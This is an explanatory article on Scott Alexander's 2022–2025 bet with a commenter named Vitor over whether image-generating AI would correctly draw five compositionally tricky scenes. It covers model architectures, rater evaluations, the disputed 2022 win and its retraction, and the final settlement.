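# Scott Alexander's "Now I Really Won That AI Bet" and the wager on image compositionality

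## The failures of DALL-E 2 and the bet of June 2022

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet Vitor, a commenter on his blog, $100 that by June 2025 an image-generating AI would correctly draw at least three of five intricate scenes. He announced a win in September 2022 but withdrew the claim after outside raters disagreed. Alexander (2025) claimed victory again on 8 July 2025 in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, and the bet's judge agreed.

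The bet began in the comments under *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows*, one of the lighter posts on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a model that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Alexander wanted a twelve-panel stained-glass window showing the virtues of rationality, and no human artist would take the job. He was still on the waiting list for DALL-E 2, so he borrowed a friend's access and described the results in the post. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released an audio version on 31 May.

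Some panels came out well. DALL-E 2 easily produced Charles Darwin studying his finches. It also did well with the astronomer Tycho Brahe, but when Alexander asked for Brahe's pet moose as well, Brahe started to resemble Santa Claus. The panel for scholarship failed. Alexander wanted a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. DALL-E 2 drew the stained glass as a window in the library wall instead of using it as the style of the image, and none of the ravens had a key in its mouth. One attempt merged the woman and the raven into a single creature.

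DALL-E 2 lacked compositionality here, the ability to build or understand a whole from its parts and the relations between them. The most important part of compositionality for pictures is binding, which means attaching each property or relation in the prompt to the right object. Alexander reused a simpler example in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, a prompt for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table under everything. DALL-E 2 supplied spheres, cubes and most of the colours, and it put the sphere on top of the cube more often than chance would. But it did not reliably match the colours and positions to the right objects.

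Researchers who tested for this weakness also found it. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, gave the model fourteen deliberately hard prompts and got ten images for each. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten. Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, ran a larger test with much plainer prompts, such as a box on a knife. They collected 1,350 images covering 15 basic relations and asked 169 people which ones matched the prompts. On average, people accepted about 22% of the images. DALL-E 2 could easily draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon, which suggests that it succeeded with the first more because photographs of spoons in cups are common than because it understood "in" and "on". Its successor, DALL-E 3, did better on prompts of this kind,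 but *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) found it still unreliable when a scene had many objects and relations.

### How DALL-E 2 made a picture

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, set out the design for OpenAI. It worked in four steps.

1. A text encoder turned the prompt into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The encoder came from CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model with one half for text and one for images. Training had pushed the two halves to give similar numbers to a picture and its caption.
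2. A second network, the prior, took the caption and its text embedding and produced an image embedding, meaning the numbers that CLIP might assign to a picture fitting that caption. It made two candidates and kept the one closer to the text embedding.
3. A decoder turned the image embedding into a small picture, 64 pixels square. The decoder was a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise from a random image in steps.
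4. Two more diffusion models enlarged the picture, first to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels square.

For a picture x, a caption y and an image embedding z, the system samples from P(x|y) = P(z|y) · P(x|z, y), where the first factor is the prior and the second is the decoder. The equation is exact because CLIP gives each picture only one embedding. The technical history *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that OpenAI called the design unCLIP because it runs CLIP in reverse, from embedding to image.

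The weak point is z, the list of numbers that carries most of the plan of the scene to the decoder. If z records "red, blue, cube, cube, on top of" without recording which cube is which, the decoder can give the cubes the wrong colours. Ramesh and colleagues suspected this. On the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", DALL-E 2 did worse than GLIDE, an older OpenAI diffusion model that worked from the caption without a CLIP embedding. The team also encoded existing pictures with CLIP and had the decoder rebuild them, and the rebuilt versions often swapped colours between objects. A misread caption cannot explain those swaps, because the test began with images. They had also fed the caption directly to the decoder, hoping this would help it bind attributes to objects, but it helped very little.

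*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) traced CLIP's trouble representing how objects relate, and which attributes belong to which object, to its training task. CLIP learned by matching pictures to captions, which it can usually do while ignoring word order, since the wrong captions rarely describe the same objects in swapped roles. When the researchers scrambled the words in the captions, most models matched them nearly as well as before. The researchers then had models choose the right caption for a picture from pairs like "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP was right 61% of the time for verbs, 56% for spatial relations and 62% for attributes, where guessing gives 50%.

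Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) later refined this account in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They confirmed that CLIP performs close to chance when it has to match a picture to one of two captions with the colours swapped. But on one set of simple shapes, simple classifiers that they trained on the embeddings alone could name the colour of a given object 96% of the time from image embeddings and 100% of the time from text embeddings. The embeddings therefore contain the information, but it is lost when CLIP compares text with images. DALL-E 2's prior also had to go from text to image, so it is a likely place for the loss, although they did not test DALL-E 2 itself.

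### The forecast and Vitor's objection

Alexander ended the stained-glass post by predicting that the problems would go away "with a few months of future research". He refused to call the failures inherent to AI art, and guessed that "a slightly better language model" would solve most of them and that the ability to take other pictures as examples of style would solve the rest.

Gwern, an essayist on AI whom Alexander would soon propose as judge of the bet, also blamed the language side, and made a more technical version of the argument in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*. Gwern wrote that CLIP's text encoder was tiny and had learned from short captions, and that an ordinary language model of the time would do much better in its place. The essay concluded that known techniques could fix all of DALL-E 2's problems. Vitor was therefore betting under a judge who already leaned towards Alexander's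 view of the technology, though the judge only had to say what the pictures showed.

More recent evidence suggests that the guess about language models was only partly right. Better image models probably account for a good part of the improvement that Alexander expected to come from better language models. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) took three newer image models and removed nearly everything from the text embeddings except each word's meaning and position in the prompt, by averaging each word's embedding over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. An automated judge rated the resulting pictures about as highly as the normal ones, even for prompts that test binding, counting and spatial relations. In those models, the image generator works out which adjective goes with which noun. *ORCA*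 (2026) also places the problem outside the text encoder. It reports that binding failures persisted in diffusion models after designers added a stronger language model, and attributes them to poor alignment between text and image.

In the comment thread on Astral Codex Ten, Vitor argued that the problem was more basic than the choice of encoder, because getting such prompts right requires "an actual internal world model", which systems like DALL-E 2 lacked. Vitor thought language models had the same defect and did well only when the request was vague enough that mistakes didn't matter, as with poetry or loosely plotted stories. A true solution seemed to Vitor "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence, in which case three years of ordinary progress would not be enough.

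Vitor also brought up Alexander's prediction, made two years earlier, that language models would have 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by about 2022. Alexander replied that he had labelled the prediction irresponsible at the time, and that models with 10 trillion already existed. Vitor answered that those models were not dense networks like GPT, so their parameter counts made them look more impressive than they were.

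### The argument from past cases

Alexander gave his main reason in *My Bet*, an Astral Codex Ten post from the same month. He described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, and a critic, usually the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and concludes that those tasks need real intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger model of the same kind does the tasks, and the critics find new ones. This is an argument for the scaling hypothesis, the view that more data, computing power and model size will remove most present failures without fundamentally new methods.

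Alexander had checked the pattern on text. In January 2020 Marcus had published a list of prompts that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, completed absurdly. For example, it gave five as the total of two trophies plus one. Alexander tried nine of these prompts on a newer version of its successor, GPT-3, and counted between five and seven correct answers, depending on how strictly they were judged. GPT-3 gave the right number of trophies and answered that someone who grew up in Mykonos speaks Greek, but it still failed a prompt about where some keys left in a pub were.

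Marcus had since co-written a second article, about the first GPT-3. In one of its examples, the model wrote that a person drank cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it and died. Alexander tried six of the article's failures on the newer GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of six, with four clear successes and half a point for a story about a lawyer who goes to court in a bathing suit. He also tried a similar example alongside each original on the GPT-2 list, to check that OpenAI had not just taught the model Marcus's questions.

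The test had only fifteen prompts, and Alexander marked the answers himself, arguing some of the doubtful cases in the model's favour. Marcus had also chosen the prompts because an older model failed them. Language models answer with some randomness, so even that model might have got a few right on a second run, but Alexander did not report one. Still, the gap is wide, and it appeared twice in a row. Alexander extended the pattern from text to pictures only by analogy, and he said so, calling himself a "dumb pattern-matcher" who could only extend past experience. He also granted that fixing a list of failures does not prove the critic wrong. Someone could fix ELIZA, a primitive chatbot, so that it stopped greeting people mid-conversation, and it would still have nothing like human intelligence.

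### The terms

Alexander's first offer was narrower than the final bet. He proposed $100 on the raven scene alone, to be drawn by some AI before 2025. Vitor took a day or two to consider whether this captured the real disagreement, then asked for three successes out of five, with prompts from different domains that stack concepts in different ways. Alexander wrote the five scenes:

1. In stained glass, a woman in a library who has a raven on her shoulder, the raven holding a key in its mouth.
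2. In oils, a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat.
3. As digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. As a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick.
5. As pixel art, a farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands.

Most of these scenes combine things in ways photographs seldom show. Hats are usually on men, lipstick on people, and bells around necks, and basketballs are usually orange. A model that falls back on the most likely arrangement will therefore include the right things but combine them incorrectly. DALL-E 2 did this with the fourth scene, putting the lipstick on the astronaut. However, no scene quite matches Vitor's example of two interacting objects with two properties each, which would have tested binding more directly.

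The test was to take place on 1 June 2025, using the best image model of that date, as judged by Alexander. Either party could run the model or find someone else with access to it. Each prompt would get ten images, the number DALL-E 2 produced by default. A prompt passed if at least one of the ten had the scene "correct in every particular", and Alexander needed three passes to win. The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on his blog. Gwern would settle any disagreement, with Cassander as the reserve. If nobody could get access to the best model, the two bettors would try to agree on a result from its public demonstrations, and if they couldn't agree, neither would pay. They later allowed robots in place of humans, because some image models of the time refused to draw people.

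The written terms set the stake at $100, and Alexander asks Vitor for that amount in the closing post on Astral Codex Ten. Surge AI, the data-labelling company whose raters later assessed the first claimed win, wrote that Alexander stood to win $3,000.

The prompt "A man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat" is ambiguous, because grammatically either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat. A reader immediately asked whether a picture with the hat on the man would count, but the bet's terms did not cover this.

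DALL-E 2 scored 0/5. It came closest on the prompt for a farmer in a cathedral, but it placed the farmer in front of the cathedral, so Alexander did not give it credit.

### How demanding the test was

An image must be fully correct to count, but a prompt passes if any one of its ten images is. If each image is independently correct with probability p, all ten fail with probability (1 − p)^10, so the prompt passes with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)^10. The chance of passing at least three prompts out of five is then 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

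| Chance that one image is correct (p) | Chance that a prompt passes (q) | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model that gets one image in ten right would therefore win about three times out of four, but less than 1% of the time if it had only one image per prompt. The table also shows that a score of 0/5 leaves a model's accuracy uncertain. At p = 5%, a model would produce no correct image in fifty attempts about 8% of the time, yet it would win nearly one time in three.

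These figures assume that all five scenes are equally hard and that the ten images for each are independent, and neither assumption is likely to be true. Conwell and Ullman found that people accepted 87% of the pictures of a child touching a bowl but only 11% of those of a monkey touching an iguana, although the relation is the same. If a model draws three of the scenes correctly one time in six and the other two never, its average is still 10%, but its chance of winning drops from 77% to 59%. As for independence, Marcus and colleagues noticed that the ten images for a caption always came in one artistic style, even when the caption named none. If the images also share their mistakes, the chance of winning is lower than it would be with ten independent attempts.

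Marcus and colleagues thought one success in ten was a reasonable standard for a graphic artist who will pick the best image, but much too low for an AI that people must trust when safety is at stake.

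## The win claimed in September 2022 and its withdrawal

Alexander tried to settle the bet before 2025. That summer, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 237*, he asked readers to help him test some prompts on a bigger model than DALL-E 2 "in order to resolve a bet". He had in mind Imagen and Parti, which Google had announced but not opened to the public. A Google employee got permission from superiors and ran the prompts for him. He announced his win on 12 September, the date given in *Google Imagen*, part of the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's index of the blog.

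By Alexander's count in Astral Codex Ten, DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's new model, Stable Diffusion, drew none of the five scenes correctly. Parti drew two and Imagen three, which was enough to win. Parti also got a third scene right, but only in its eleventh image, and the terms allowed ten. He forgot to test Midjourney, another new model. Google had announced Imagen in May, so he thought AI had probably reached the required level before he and Vitor made the bet.

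### How Google's models worked

Like DALL-E 2, Imagen was a diffusion model that made a small picture and then enlarged it. The main difference was the text encoder, which processed the prompt. Imagen used a large language model that Google had already trained for other purposes, as The Next Web's *Google takes on OpenAI with flashy text to image generator* reported. The model, T5, had learned from text alone, by filling in gaps in passages. Word order matters much more often for filling gaps than it did for CLIP's caption-matching. The word missing from "the horse is eating the ___" is probably a food, while the word missing from "the ___ is eating the grass" is probably an animal.

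Imagen also didn't use the single image embedding that contained most of DALL-E 2's plan of the scene. Its diffusion model worked directly from the text encoder's numbers for each part of the prompt, so it had a better chance of keeping "lipstick" with "fox". Google's researchers reported in their 2022 paper on Imagen that enlarging the text encoder improved the pictures, and their match with the prompts, much more than enlarging the diffusion model did.

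According to The Next Web, people in Google's own tests preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for both image quality and match with the prompts. Both models struggled when a prompt combined things that rarely go together, but Imagen often produced a few good images, for example of a panda making latte art, and the bet required only a few.

Parti used autoregressive image generation, which means making a picture as a sequence of pieces, each predicted from the prompt and the pieces before it. One network translated pictures into sequences of codes and back again. A second network read the prompt and predicted the codes one at a time. For a prompt y and a picture made of the codes x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the picture is

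P(x₁, …, xₙ | y) = P(x₁ | y) · P(x₂ | x₁, y) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, y).

Each prediction therefore depends on the whole prompt and everything drawn so far. If Parti has already drawn an astronaut's face without lipstick, it can become more likely to put lipstick on the fox. However, Parti cannot go back and correct an earlier piece. Google's 2022 paper on Parti reported that the pictures kept improving as the model grew to 20 billion parameters, which is what the scaling hypothesis predicts.

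Alexander's scores fit Gwern's view that CLIP's text encoder was limiting DALL-E 2. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion both used a CLIP text encoder and both scored zero, while neither of Google's models relied on CLIP. But the four models also differed in size and training data, and five prompts are too few to separate these causes. The scores also don't show whether Imagen's design was better than Parti's, since they differed by only one image.

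### The raters' verdict

Many readers thought that Imagen's pictures did not match the prompts, and Marcus published a response accusing Google of having "snookered" Alexander. In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander answered that Google had only done what he asked. It had sent him ten images per prompt, and he had published four. He said that the four always included the best of the ten and that the other six made little difference. He granted that Marcus had made some sensible points about how little five examples can prove.

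Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, then put the question to the company's raters. In June he had already given 15 raters the prompts that Marcus used against GPT-3, to see how people would complete them. Surge AI published the new results on 29 September as *Evaluating Generative AI*.

Surge first showed raters Imagen's pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Next, ten raters saw each picture with its prompt and judged whether the picture was accurate. Finally, Surge ran the same prompts through DALL-E 2, and 20 raters compared the two models' pictures on a five-point scale without knowing which model had made which.

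| Scene | Alexander's verdict on Imagen | Surge's raters on Imagen | Model the raters preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in a top hat | Correct | Correct: 9 of 10 accepted one image, 7 of 10 accepted two others | Imagen, slightly |
| Llama with a bell on its tail | Correct | Tied: 5 of 10 accepted one image | Imagen |
| Farmer with a red basketball | Correct | Wrong | DALL-E 2, slightly |
| Raven with a key | Wrong | Wrong | Imagen |
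| Fox in lipstick | Wrong | Wrong | DALL-E 2 |

The cat scene was the only one that Alexander and the raters agreed Imagen had drawn correctly, but the rater who rejected the best image thought it looked like neither an oil painting nor a factory. Those who rejected the other two images either could not recognise a factory or thought that the robot, which Imagen had drawn instead of a man, was not looking at the cat. Raters asked to guess the prompt noticed the cat's top hat, but none mentioned a factory or said that the robot was looking at the cat. Someone who read "correct in every particular" strictly could have rejected this scene too.

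The best image of the llama had a round object near its tail. Some raters accepted it as the bell, while others thought it was a globe, or that the robot might be holding it. One objection was that the rider looked like a teenager, not a child. In another image, the bell was on the llama's rump instead of its tail. The raters who guessed the prompt put the bell around the llama's neck or hanging from its snout. Surge AI listed the best image among Imagen's successes, although five out of ten raters is not a majority.

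Alexander described Imagen's figure only as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer", and pointed to its little hat. He gave Imagen credit because he thought asking for a robot had made it harder to draw a farmer. None of the ten raters saw a farmer in any of Imagen's images. Some raters thought DALL-E 2's robots looked much more like farmers, or at least noticed plants in the background, which also weakens Alexander's excuse.

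The raters did not think the robot was inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red to them. Several who guessed the prompt also noticed that the ball was floating above the robot's hand. These details were less clear-cut than the missing farmer. One of the raters who compared the models thought Imagen had drawn two red balls, one of them inside a cathedral. Alexander had also been stricter with DALL-E 2 on this scene, and said he was being "unkind" when he rejected its farmer for being outside the cathedral.

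Alexander had conceded the last two scenes, but he saw progress in both. He was right about the raven, since the raters also preferred Imagen's version. The fox scene is more important, because putting the lipstick on the right character directly tests binding. Alexander thought Imagen at least seemed to understand that the lipstick belonged on the fox. But the raters saw no lipstick in Imagen's pictures, while DALL-E 2 had put it on the fox in some images and on the astronaut in others. Surge acknowledged that Alexander might have sharper copies in which the lipstick was visible.

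The guessing test suggests why Alexander's count was so generous. Several raters noticed that the fox was standing on the astronaut's hand, so the astronaut was not really holding it. The writer of Surge's post had missed this, and thought anyone expecting to see a fox being held could easily miss it. Alexander may have overlooked similar errors because he knew all the prompts, and he also stood to win the bet.

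Ten raters are too few to settle a close case like the llama, but a different verdict on it could not have changed the result, because Alexander also needed the farmer. Surge sells human evaluation, so it had a commercial reason to show that such tests matter, but it had no obvious reason to favour Vitor. In its post, Surge called itself "AI optimists" and predicted that future models would soon draw all five scenes.

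The tied vote explains why Alexander later gave two different scores, both below the three he needed. In 2022 he wrote that most people thought one or two of the scenes matched, which is correct if the tie can count either way. In Astral Codex Ten in 2025, he wrote that the evaluators had given him one out of five, which counts the tie as a failure.

### The robots

Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander had the people in the prompts replaced with robots. He wrote that even the revised prompts triggered surprisingly many of Google's safety warnings. The bet's written terms specified a man, a woman, a child and a farmer, and did not mention robots.

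In July 2025 Alexander wrote that "we agreed that robots could stand in for humans". Vitor denied this in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, saying that Alexander had simply made the substitution. Alexander replied in the blog's *Open Thread 390*, accepting that he had changed the terms slightly to deal with the models' limitations and had not consulted Vitor.

The change could have made the test harder or easier. Alexander had a point that "robot farmer" adds a requirement, since the model has to make one figure look like both. But the cat scene was difficult partly because hats usually belong on men, and replacing the man with a robot may have made it less likely that the hat would end up on the wrong figure, though DALL-E 2 still sometimes put it on the robot. Since the cat was Imagen's only clear success, Imagen might have scored even lower with the original prompts.

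### Whether an early test could count

The bet's terms set the test for June 2025, so read literally, they did not allow anyone to win in 2022. An early success could still have been a good reason to settle, since the best model of 2025 would presumably be able to draw anything Imagen could. But settling early would have required a new agreement, which needed Vitor's consent.

Vitor had a good reason to refuse. If early tests count, Alexander can keep trying new models until one passes, without being penalized for failures. A single test on a fixed date prevents this. By the same simplified calculation as before, a model that gets one image in twenty right has a 32% chance of winning a single test. If Alexander tries three such models, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%.

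Alexander also skipped the bet's procedure for disputes. Gwern was supposed to settle any disagreement between the bettors, but Alexander claimed the win without first asking Vitor whether he agreed. He eventually deferred to Surge's raters, who had no role under the bet's terms.

### The retraction and Vitor's complaint

Alexander withdrew his claim nine days after Surge published its results. In an entry dated 8 October 2022 on *Mistakes*, the Astral Codex Ten page where he lists his significant errors, he wrote "I retract my claim to have won," explaining that Chen had surveyed many more people and that on average they did not think enough of the pictures matched.

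He also announced the retraction in one of the blog's open threads, which Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen* quotes. He said the bet was presumably still on and added "Sorry to Vitor and others". He planned to return to it "sometime in or before 2025", so he had not given up on winning early.

Vitor first complained publicly about Alexander's behavior in July 2025, after the second claim of victory. In the same comment in which he denied agreeing to the robots, he called the 2022 announcement "a very bad experience". Alexander had not asked him whether he agreed with the result. Vitor woke up to hundreds of comments that treated the bet as over, and he had no blog or company of his own from which to answer. He responded mildly at first because so much social pressure was hard to resist and he wanted to work out whether he was the one who had misjudged the pictures.

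The retraction did not make things better for Vitor, who wrote that Alexander had apologised to "a bunch of famous people" but never to him. Alexander had in fact apologised to Vitor by name in the open thread, but only in a few words addressed to the blog's whole readership. He later admitted that he had not consulted Vitor about the retraction or the apology either. Vitor had expected Alexander to treat him as an equal and try to understand his view, but felt he had been "just a prop" for producing more posts. He did not think Alexander had meant any harm, but asked him to be more careful about the difference in power between himself and his readers.

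Alexander accepted the criticism in Astral Codex Ten, where he also reported that Vitor had conceded the bet. He agreed that he had behaved badly by changing the terms, claiming victory, retracting the claim, apologising, and then claiming victory again in 2025, all without consulting Vitor. He apologised and wrote that his excitement about the question had made him forget that this was "a real bet against a real person".

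## The tests of 2024 and 2025 and the settlement

After Alexander withdrew his claim, his yearly forecasting contest asked whether any model would win the bet by the end of 2023. He later wrote in Astral Codex Ten that prediction-market users had put the chance of Chen granting the win that year at 62%, but he didn't date the figure. The forecasting site Metaculus ran the same question, and Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows an undated community forecast of 90% from 85 forecasters. The question was open from 22 December 2022 to 31 December 2023, and the 90% is probably the last forecast before it closed.

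The question resolved No. Events forecast at 90% should still fail to happen one time in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill. They also had to predict both how good the models would get and how strict Chen would be.

### DALL-E 3 and Midjourney

To resolve the question, Chen ran the five prompts again on two newer models and collected ten images per prompt from each. Five of Surge's raters judged every image. Chen (2024) published the results on 8 January in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*.

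Midjourney got none of its fifty images right. It often merged the astronaut and the fox into one creature, and sometimes did the same with the man and the cat. One of its farmer pictures had a basketball for a sun and trees growing out of basketballs.

DALL-E 3 did much better, but its successes were very uneven:

- **Cat:** nine of the ten images were correct. In the other one, the cat had no top hat. The raters agreed that the prompt most likely meant the hat to be on the cat, which was the reading everyone had been using anyway.
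- **Farmer:** two of the ten were correct. Most of the basketballs looked more orange than red, and Chen thought that even the red ones could have been redder.
- **Llama:** none was correct. The bell was never on the tail or anywhere near it.
- **Raven:** none was correct. The key was never in the raven's mouth or on any other part of the bird.
- **Fox:** none was correct, but two came close. In one, the fox had lipstick but was not quite in the astronaut's hands. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but it was not clear that the fox had lipstick on.

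DALL-E 3 therefore scored 2/5. It would have reached the three scenes the bet required if one image had combined the best parts of the two near misses.

Chen expected people to dispute those two images, so he showed them to raters who write detailed image prompts as part of their work and asked them to describe what they saw. He published two descriptions of each image. In both descriptions of the first, the fox was floating near the astronaut, and only one mentioned lipstick. For the second, one rater saw a cherry popping out of the fox's mouth and the other saw its tongue sticking out. Some forecasters were furious with Chen over the result, but these descriptions support his verdict.

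DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 images right (22%). By the earlier calculation, a model that managed 22% on every scene would win the bet more than 99% of the time. DALL-E 3 lost because nine of those 11 images were of the same scene, the one with the cat. Surge AI still expected a model to win by 2025.

### How DALL-E 3 learned from better captions

Betker, Goh and colleagues described the main change that OpenAI made for DALL-E 3 in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*. Image models learn from pictures paired with text, most of it from the web. People who write captions usually name the main subject but leave out the position, number and colour of objects. Some captions barely describe the picture. One photograph of a bathtub came with only an advertisement for a plumbing shop's website, and a picture of an iron on a quilt came with the words "is he finished...just about!" A model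 trained on such captions has few examples from which to learn to connect "red" with one object and "blue" with another.

OpenAI's answer was to have a machine write new captions, in three steps.

1. The team trained a captioner, a language model that also receives CLIP's embedding of the picture. For a picture i with caption words t₁ to tₙ, training maximised the sum over j of log P(tⱼ | the preceding words, F(i)), where F(i) is the embedding.
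2. This first captioner also tended to leave out details. The team therefore trained it further on a small set of long captions that covered the surroundings, colours, style and any visible text.
3. They ran the improved captioner on every picture in the training set. DALL-E 3 then learned from a mixture of 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. The originals were there to stop the model from depending on the captioner's habits, such as always starting with "a".

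The captioner is built on CLIP, which has trouble with binding. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh traced that trouble to the step where CLIP compares text with images, so a captioner that reads the image embedding directly could avoid it.

To isolate the effect of the captions, Betker and colleagues trained three otherwise identical diffusion models on the same pictures. The first used the original captions, the second used 95% short machine-written captions, and the third used 95% long ones. Each model made 50,000 pictures, which the team scored by how closely CLIP's embedding of the picture matched its embedding of the caption. Both models trained with machine-written captions did slightly better than the first when the test used original captions, and clearly better when it used long ones.

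This is weak evidence about binding, because CLIP could score a picture with lipstick on the astronaut about as well as one with lipstick on the fox. The tests of the finished model are more relevant. On a benchmark that scores whether objects have the right colours, DALL-E 3 got 81.1% and DALL-E 2 got 59.2%. For shapes, they got 67.5% and 54.7%. The team warned that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, which they did not describe, so these gains can't all be due to the captions.

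Because DALL-E 3 was trained on long captions, it worked best with long prompts, so OpenAI had its language model, GPT-4, expand short prompts before DALL-E 3 drew them. For example, GPT-4 turned "a bird scaring a scarecrow" into a paragraph in which a large bird swoops down and the scarecrow seems to tremble. The added detail can spell out a relation that the image model would otherwise get backwards.

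### Imagen 3

The next claims of success were for Google's newer models. A reader told Alexander that Imagen had passed in September 2024, but the reader had not posted the pictures publicly and could not remember all the details. In December someone else ran the prompts on Imagen 3 and published the results. The test had only four images per prompt, and Google's filter blocked one of the cat images and one of the farmer images.

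The person who ran this test scored it 4/5. Alexander, who stood to win the bet, later scored the same pictures 3/5. They both accepted the cat, the farmer and the llama, which finally had the bell on its tail. Both also rejected the raven, which Alexander said was because the picture wasn't stained glass. They disagreed only about the fox, because Alexander saw no lipstick.

Either score would have been enough to pass, and both came from fewer than half the permitted images. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that AI had "technically" passed in December, but the terms set the test for 1 June 2025, and no independent rater had checked the pictures. In 2022, Alexander had counted three correct scenes where Surge's raters counted only one or two. At 3/5, one reversed judgment would have changed the result, and even the person who ran the test worried that Chen might not find the basketball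 red enough. Alexander tried to reach Chen for a ruling, got no answer, and decided to wait for June.

### The final test

On 1 June 2025 a reader generated the pictures with ChatGPT, using the image generation built into OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that all five were correct on the first attempt.

| Scene | DALL-E 3, by Chen's raters | Imagen 3, by the person who ran the test | Imagen 3, by Alexander | GPT-4o, by Alexander |
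|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with a key | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Cat in a top hat | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Llama with a bell on its tail | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Fox in lipstick | Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Farmer with a red basketball | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Total | 2/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |

OpenAI began offering the model to ChatGPT users on 25 March 2025, according to the company's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), not in May, as Alexander wrote. The programmer Willison recalled in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that OpenAI had first shown GPT-4o's pictures in May 2024 and then took more than ten months to release the feature. Alexander's error does not affect the bet, because both dates fall before the test.

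Gwern ruled for Alexander: "I think I agree he has clearly won the bet." The only detail Gwern discussed was the basketball, which he was willing to call red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. He was appealing to colour constancy. People allow for the light in a scene when they judge an object's colour, so a red ball in yellowish light can look red even if its pixels are closer to orange.

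One commenter on Astral Codex Ten disagreed, calling the ball "obviously orange", the normal colour of a basketball, and arguing that a human artist would have made it unmistakably red. The objection is reasonable, since Surge's raters had rejected most of DALL-E 3's basketballs for looking orange and might have rejected this one too.

Readers also questioned three of the other pictures:

- **The stained glass:** in a real window, strips of metal hold the pieces of glass together. One reader noticed that many of the dark lines in the picture, especially around the woman's face, did not connect to anything. Another found the picture only half convincing as stained glass, and thought that the old-fashioned window inside it showed a blurry understanding of the request.
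- **The factory:** one reader saw nothing that clearly identified the background as a factory. Someone else pointed to the pipes and a large wheel, but the first reader thought they looked more like an old boiler room, with too many pipe joints in places that made no sense.
- **The fox:** a reader doubted that the animal was a fox, because it had no proper snout. Another defended it as a normal cartoon fox, drawn so that the lipstick would show.

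The complaint about the stained glass is the strongest of these, because the terms required each scene to be "correct in every particular", which includes the style. But it has little to do with compositionality, since the objectors were not complaining that the key was in the wrong place or that the lipstick was on the astronaut.

Alexander needed only three of the five scenes to win, so a judge would have had to uphold three of the four objections to reverse the result. No reader made a case for rejecting three. One reader doubted both the stained glass and the fox but accepted the basketball and suggested 4/5 as a fairer score. Another complained about the factory but agreed that Alexander had won. Even if a judge had rejected three pictures, those were only first attempts, and the terms allowed nine more for each scene.

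The first attempts also suggest that GPT-4o was well above the level the bet required. If each image is independently correct with probability p, all five first attempts succeed with probability p⁵, which reaches 50% when p is about 87%. An even chance of winning the bet required a p of only 6.7%, and at that rate all five first attempts would succeed in about one of every 740,000 sets of five.

Five images are a small sample. A model that gets 55% of its images right would produce five successes in a row about one time in twenty, so the true rate could be well below 87%. On a stricter count, if only three of the five first attempts were correct, the estimate is 60%, still nearly three times DALL-E 3's 22%. In hindsight, Alexander thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which he described as getting some scenes right "by coincidence".

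### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-4o's pictures

OpenAI has published much less about this model than about DALL-E 2. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) places image generation "deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o, the same model that handles text in ChatGPT. It also states that the model is autoregressive, unlike DALL-E, which is a diffusion model. According to the launch post, OpenAI trained the model on the joint distribution of online images and text, so it learned how images relate to words and to one another.

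The company also advertised better binding, writing that other systems struggle with about five to eight objects while GPT-4o can handle 10 to 20. Its example was a grid of sixteen items, including an orange cat in a black baseball cap and a blue and white giraffe. That picture was the best of five attempts, and several others in the post were the best of eight or more, so they don't show how often the model succeeded.

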